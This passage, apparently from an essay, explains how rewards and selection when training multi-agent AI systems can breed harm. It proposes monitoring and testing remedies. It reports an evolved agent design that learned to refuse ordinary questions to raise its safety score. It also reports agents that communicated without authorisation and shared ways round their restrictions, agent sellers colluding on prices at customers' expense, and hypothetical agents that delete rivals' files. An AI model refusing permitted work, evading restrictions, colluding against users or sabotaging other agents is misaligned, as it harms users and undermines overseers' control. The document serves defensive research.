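A training team can also deduct points for specific kinds of interference, such as deleting another agent's files or shutting down its programs. This removes the reward for harm while still leaving agents able to affect one another. If the team catches sabotage with probability q and deducts p points, the expected penalty for an attack is qp. In a shared sandbox with eight attempts, an attack that lowers the attacker's score by 0.05 and a rival's by 0.5 is no longer rewarded once qp exceeds about 0.02. A penalty of 0.2 is enough if the team catches at least 11% of attacks.

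A penalty for listed harmful acts also rewards agents for avoiding detection. An agent that does the same damage in an unlisted way is not penalized. A difference reward doesn't need a list, because it penalizes any damage that lowers the team's result, except where another agent would have done the same damage anyway. A broad penalty can punish harmless contact and leave agents unwilling to work together.

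AgentBreeder shows how a search can improve agents' safety scores without making the agents safer. In one version of the search, Rosser and Foerster scored each agent design on its ability and on the safety of its replies to malicious prompts. Within each cluster of similar designs, they bred from those that no other design beat on both scores. They report that safety scores rose by an average of 79.4% over three runs, with no loss of ability compared with typical starting designs.

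The runs behind that average differed widely. The safest starting design scored 40.8%. The best designs from two of the runs scored 86.0% and 84.4%, but the best from the third scored only 49.2%. The third run also produced a design with a safety score of 95.2%, which Rosser and Foerster excluded because it had learned to refuse ordinary questions. That design scored 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, compared with about 86% for the starting designs.

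Selecting only for ability changed safety little, as theory would predict for designs that never interact, unless the features that improve ability also affect safety. A search that rewarded unsafe replies gave only weak evidence for the paper's claim that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones. The worst design gave unsafe replies 81.6% of the time, but one starting design had already reached 76.8%, and the margins of error overlap. None of these tests measured harm to other agents, so a training team worried about sabotage would need a score for such harm.

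### When a team works against everyone else

Team rewards can encourage members to cooperate against people outside the team. Anthropic's sellers matched prices, which raised their joint profits at their customers' expense. Suppose three sellers each gain $10 by raising prices and their customers lose $40 in total. A team reward based on the sellers' total profit rises by $30, and so does a difference reward based on the same total. If the developers subtract the customers' losses from that total, it falls by $10 instead.

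Overseers are harder to include, because deceiving them may not affect the score. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication between its agents began when they generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. The agents then shared ways round the restrictions on them. This is only indirect evidence against team rewards, because training agents to collaborate isn't the same as giving them a team reward. But it suggests that agents may keep cooperating when their developers want them to work independently. Developers therefore need to monitor for unauthorised help between agents as well as sabotage.

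Selecting whole teams can also make it more rewarding for teams to harm each other. Suppose a hundred candidates are split into ten teams that can interact, and selection depends on each team's lead over the average score. Harming a rival then helps a team if the rival loses more than nine times as much as the team itself does. For a hundred candidates competing alone, the rival would have to lose more than 99 times as much. Running teams in separate environments removes this incentive. If that isn't possible, developers can score the teams against a fixed panel of teams.

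Keeping only the best few teams quickly reduces diversity, just as keeping only the best few families does in hens. To preserve variety, AgentBreeder breeds from every cluster of similar agents, and *Group-Evolving Agents* rewards novelty. These methods preserve harmful variants as readily as useful ones, so developers still have to test the variants they keep.

### Making harm possible during testing

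Software tests can hide harm, as beak trimming probably did in Craig's 1982 trial. Suppose two agents solve problems equally well, but one deletes other agents' files whenever it runs short of disk space. If each has a machine to itself during testing, they get the same score, and selection is as likely to keep one as the other. If agents that run short of space also tend to attempt harder problems, selection may even favour the agent that deletes files.

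The training team needs some tests in which agents share files, limited computing time or other things they could fight over. The score also has to reflect any damage they do to each other. When one agent removes another's file, the loss won't affect the score if the test ends before the victim needs the file or if the team records only the saboteur's result.

Testing agents in a shared environment and keeping the highest individual scorers would again reward harm to rivals, which isolation had prevented. Shared tests should therefore use team scores or difference rewards, and run inside a sandbox that protects everything outside it.

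### Comparing an agent with its ancestor

The most direct way to test whether selection has bred harm is to put the selected agent and its ancestor in turn in the same place in a team and compare how their partners do. Both runs should use the same partners, tasks and random events. The table gives a hypothetical result for a team of four.

| | With the ancestor | With the selected agent | Change |
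|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Average score of its three partners | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Team total | 200 | 197 | −3 |

The agent's own score has risen by almost a quarter, but the team's score has fallen. If the partners had lost only two points each, the team would have gained six, but the agent would still be more harmful to its partners than its ancestor was. The people training the agent should therefore look at the partners' scores separately from the team's.

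Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If the change in the partners' average has a standard deviation of 10 points across pairs of runs, 100 pairs give a standard error of 1 point, which is enough to detect a fall of 3 points reliably.

If the partners' scores fall, selection isn't necessarily the cause. Repeatedly rewriting an agent could change its behaviour even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled for this with a version in which survival was random, and the same control would work here. The partners may also do worse only because the agent uses more of a limited resource. If so, they should recover when the training team supplies more of it. The task should also be one in which everyone can do well, because in a contest with one winner, any improvement in the agent lowers its opponents' scores.

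A training team could put these remedies together as follows.

1. List everything that candidates share during training, including files, servers and opponents, and check whether a candidate's score depends on which others are running.
2. Close any channel the task doesn't need. Where candidates must compete, score them against a fixed panel.
3. Where candidates must work together, put each one in many different teams and select on team scores, or on difference rewards if the simulator can replay events. Count losses to users in the team's result.
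4. Save the ancestor, and run a second population in which survival is random.
5. Every few generations, put selected agents, randomly chosen descendants and the ancestor in the same teams, with resources that they could fight over, and record every partner's score.
6. Repeat the comparison with copies and with unfamiliar agents as partners. Also test a team made up entirely of selected agents, which can reveal harm that replacing one agent at a time would miss.
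7. If partners do worse with the selected agents than with both the ancestor and the randomly chosen descendants, stop copying those agents. Find out how they cause the harm, and change the scoring or close the channel before going back to an earlier version.
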